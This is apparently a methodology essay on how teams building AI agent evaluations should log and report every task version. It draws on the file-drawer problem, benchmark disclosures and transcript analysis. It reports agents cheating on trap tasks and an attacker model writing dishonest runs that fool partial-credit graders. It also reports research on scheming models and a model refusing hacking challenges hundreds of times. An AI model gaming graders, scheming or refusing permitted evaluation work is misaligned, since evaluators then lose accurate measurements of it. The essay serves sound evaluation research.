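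The team can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what makes a draft acceptable. It might require that a person can complete the task within the rules, that the grader passes that person's solution, and that an agent told about the shortcut can use it. The team then keeps the first draft that meets these conditions. If the team needs a trial run to see whether agents notice the shortcut, it can use an older model whose results it does not plan to report.

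### The file drawer

Other sciences have the same problem with whole studies. In *The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals publish the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers. He also calculated how many unpublished studies it would take to cancel a published finding.

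His method expresses each result as a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero. If k published studies have z-scores that add up to Σz, and X unpublished studies average zero, the combined z-score is Σz/√(k + X). Setting this equal to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, gives

X = (Σz)²/2.706 − k

If five scenarios each have a z-score of 2, it would take about 32 unreported null results to cancel the finding. For a single scenario with the same score, the number is about 0.5, so one unreported draft is enough.

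The formula can be too reassuring. Selection leaves the least favourable results unpublished, so their average may be below zero. A researcher can also get a very high z-score by running one faulty scenario hundreds of times, but the repetition doesn't rule out an artefact.

Researchers can also mislead themselves within a single study. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. Allowing researchers to drop one of three experimental conditions raised the rate of false findings from 5% to 12.6%. Also allowing three other common choices after they had seen the data, such as whether to collect more, raised it to 60.7%.

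They also ran a real experiment in which students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to be about a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song. They first described the experiment without mentioning a third song. To prevent such results, they proposed that researchers report every condition, including failed ones, and that anyone who excludes observations also report the result with those observations included. Both rules apply naturally to task versions.

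*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It criticises both for relying on anecdotes, attributing human traits too readily and lacking a strong theoretical framework. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. To judge whether she had invented a name, readers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Similarly, to judge a striking transcript of a scheming model, they would need to know how many other scenarios were tried and produced no scheming.

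One genuine case of scheming would show that a model can scheme, however many versions of the task the researcher tried first. The unreported versions matter when the researcher claims that the model tends to scheme, or when it is unclear whether the model was scheming or had misunderstood the task.

### What benchmark developers disclose

Some developers publish counts of what they rejected. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, introduce PerfRace, a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster. They began with 103,475 candidate projects and list how many failed each check, down to 11 that they lost to errors in the assessment itself. The filter left 239 projects for closer work by an agent and a human reviewer:

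| Stage | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Exploring the project and designing the task | 132 |
| Building the task and calibrating the measurements | 6 |
| Testing for ways to cheat | 0 |
| Final review | 1 |
| Accepted | 100 tasks |

Nearly all the rejections came before the stage where the procedure tries out an optimised version of the software, so disappointing results are unlikely to explain them. (The 132 include any project with no record of reaching the second stage.) The zero is harder to interpret. It may mean that the reviewers repaired every weakness they found, but Tan and colleagues count only one attempt to cheat for 60 of the 100 accepted tasks, so some weaknesses may remain.

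Other developers deliberately select tasks by their results. Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, tested candidate scenarios on six models and favoured those that produced disagreement between models, widely varying scores or a safety problem. Xiao removed or revised scenarios that every model passed or that were ambiguous, broken or too similar to one another. This makes sense for a test meant to tell agents apart, since a task that every agent passes cannot do that.

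Dropping failed versions also changes what the scores mean. Suppose one agent cheats on 12 of 100 candidate traps and another on 8, and all the cheating occurs within the same 20 traps. If the team keeps only those 20, the cheating rates become 60% and 40%, and the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 20. Xiao therefore describes the 68 selected scenarios as a diagnostic stress set, not a probability sample of workplace requests. The benchmark's rules also call for records of retired scenarios, which would help readers follow later changes.

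*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested whether an agent can fool graders that give partial credit. For each honest run, a language model tried to write a dishonest run that ended with the same progress but earned a higher score. It made three attempts on each of 18 tasks. Of the 54 attempts, 37 followed the rules, and they produced a matching run for 15 tasks. The other three tasks could not be built. On ten of the 15, a grader that rewards the best point reached during a run gave the dishonest run over 0.1 more credit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

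The attacker therefore succeeded on 67% of the 15 tasks with a match, or 56% of all 18 tasks. Yang and colleagues report both figures. The higher one measures how vulnerable the grader is once an attacker has a suitable run, and the lower one measures how often this attacker succeeded from start to finish. If they had reported only the 15 completed pairs, readers could not have calculated the lower figure.

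Singh went further in a follow-up study, which registered comparisons between six memory systems and the agent without memory. Three of the systems failed preset checks and never ran, but Singh still corrected for all six comparisons, giving each missing one a p-value of 1. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The three available p-values were therefore multiplied by 6, 5 and 4 instead of 3, 2 and 1, and all three results remained significant.

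Singh's trap set also changed between studies, from 22 traps to 60. Singh wrote the second set after a pilot study, feedback from mock reviews and the results of the first set, and so knew a good deal about how the systems behaved. To limit the resulting bias, Singh used quotas for each type of trap, random secret values and a frozen file, but acknowledges that these measures do not remove it. Singh did not count an earlier set of results because an audit found that agents could reach the hidden answers. That flaw would have been a good reason to discard those results whatever the scores were.

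Mistakes can also come to light after publication. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems and has 43 in the new version. Readers can see from the version label that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

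### Finding a failed construct in the transcripts

It is rarely possible to tell from a pass rate alone that a trap is faulty. The UK AI Security Institute found a serious problem by analysing 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted this refusal as its answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

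AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the challenges it had refused to attempt. If the tests had been designed to tempt the model to misbehave, evaluators could have mistaken the same refusals for restraint.

Faulty tasks can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how often frontier agents passed an airline task in all five runs of τ-bench, the customer-service test. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate this rate by nearly 50%. Better design would prevent some of these faults, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot anticipate every way an agent might exploit a task, so someone still has to examine the logs.

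Each of the faults described earlier leaves signs in the transcripts, and the team can confirm it with a separate check:

| Fault | What the transcripts contain | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No legitimate way to succeed | Agents try to follow the rules, meet the same obstacle and fail | Ask a person to complete the task within the rules |
| Unnoticed shortcut | No agent opens the relevant folder or mentions the shortcut | Tell an agent where the shortcut is and see whether it can use it |
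| Grader rejects honest work | A run marked as cheating contains the full calculation and no forbidden action | Run the grader on an honest solution written by hand |

AISI began by reading a sample of failed runs. A team that uses traps also needs to read the passes, because an unnoticed shortcut leads only to passes. With 50 runs, the team can probably read every transcript. For larger sets, it can start with simple measures such as the length of each transcript and the number of calls to each tool. AISI used such measures to establish the extent of the refusals. Ideally, the reviewer would not know which draft the team hopes to keep.

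### What goes in a version log

A version log records every task version the team tried, with its results and the reason the team kept or dropped it. An entry for an early draft of the answer-file trap might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Readable answer file, draft 3, with a hash of its files |
| Construct | Whether the agent opens a solution it could reach |
| Change from draft 2 | Moved the solution from a hidden folder to the project's notes |
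| Runs | Ten on the old agent and ten on the new one, with none excluded |
| Results | The grader recorded a read in no runs of the old agent and four of the new one |
| Decision | Dropped |
| Reason | The new agent's search tool opens every file automatically, and the grader counted this as a read |
| How the team found the fault | By reading transcripts after seeing the results |
| Could it have found the fault without the results? | Yes, by running the search tool on an empty project |
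| Who decided | Two developers, both of whom had seen the results |
| Applied to other versions? | Yes, the team checked all the other traps for the same fault |

The last four fields matter most. This team found a real fault, but it looked for one because the new agent had done badly. It reduced the bias described earlier by checking every other trap for the same fault. The reader can also question the decision, for example by arguing that an agent whose tools open every file is a risk in itself and that the trap should have stayed.

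The team should log every version it ran a model on, including those used only in trial runs. It can leave out corrections made before any model was run on the task, because nobody could have chosen those by their results. The team should write down its reason for dropping a version before it runs the next one, while it does not yet know which version will give the result it wants.

### Results with and without the disputed versions

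Versions with a clear fault belong in the log but not in the main score. For the others, the team can follow the rule Simmons and colleagues proposed and report the result with and without them. Suppose the agent passes all five final traps, but the team dropped two other traps for debatable reasons after the agent failed them. With the five final traps, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. With all seven, the observed failure rate is 29% and the upper bound is 66%. A reader who rejects the team's reasons can use the figures for all seven.

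The six invalid traps in *DreamBench-SWE* show how much such a choice can matter. Singh's main comparison was between a system that stores notes word for word and a more elaborate hybrid system. The results for each group of traps make it possible to recalculate the totals without the six:

| System | All 60 traps | Without the six invalid traps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 21 of 180 runs (12%) | 3 of 162 (2%) |
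| Word-for-word notes | 89 of 180 (49%) | 89 of 162 (55%) |
| Hybrid system | 95 of 180 (53%) | 86 of 162 (53%) |

The hybrid system is slightly ahead on the full set and slightly behind on the reduced one, so the choice of traps determines which system is ahead. Singh found no significant difference on the full set and did not claim that the hybrid system was better.

Whether these six traps are faulty is also debatable. The system with word-for-word notes failed all 18 runs that the agent without memory passed. Its notes may have led it to act on false lessons, which four of the traps were designed to detect. Deleting the six traps and their results would have hidden this possibility.

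### Objections to keeping a log

Logging failed task versions lets readers see how many attempts came before the final one, and it may save another team from building the same faulty trap. Some developers will object that invalid tasks only add noise. That is a good reason to leave them out of the score, but logging them doesn't affect the score.

A more serious problem is that publishing old traps can reveal current ones. If draft 3 hides the answer in the project's notes, a developer who reads about it can guess what draft 4 looks like, and so can a model trained on the published log. The team can publish the number of versions, the results and a general reason for each decision, but keep the tasks secret until it retires the trap. PerfRace, for instance, gives counts for each stage without revealing anything about the rejected tasks. An auditor can read the full log under a confidentiality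 agreement. If the team also publishes hashes of the abandoned versions, others can check later that nobody has rewritten them.

Nobody outside the team can be sure that the log is complete, because an author can leave out an embarrassing draft. Leaving one out is harder if the harness automatically adds an entry whenever it runs a model on a new version, and an auditor can also compare the log with the model provider's bills. Even without an auditor, authors who publish a log make a claim they could have avoided by not mentioning earlier drafts. If they report twelve versions when there were thirty, a colleague or a leaked file could expose the false claim.

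Disclosure can also make careful authors look worse than careless ones. Yang and colleagues could have quoted only the 67% success rate, and Singh has to state in the abstract that the original study's main comparison found no significant difference. Listing eleven abandoned drafts invites doubts that a team with no log avoids. Fixing this is mostly up to the people who read and commission such tests, who can ask every team for a log and treat a result without one as the product of an unknown number of drafts.
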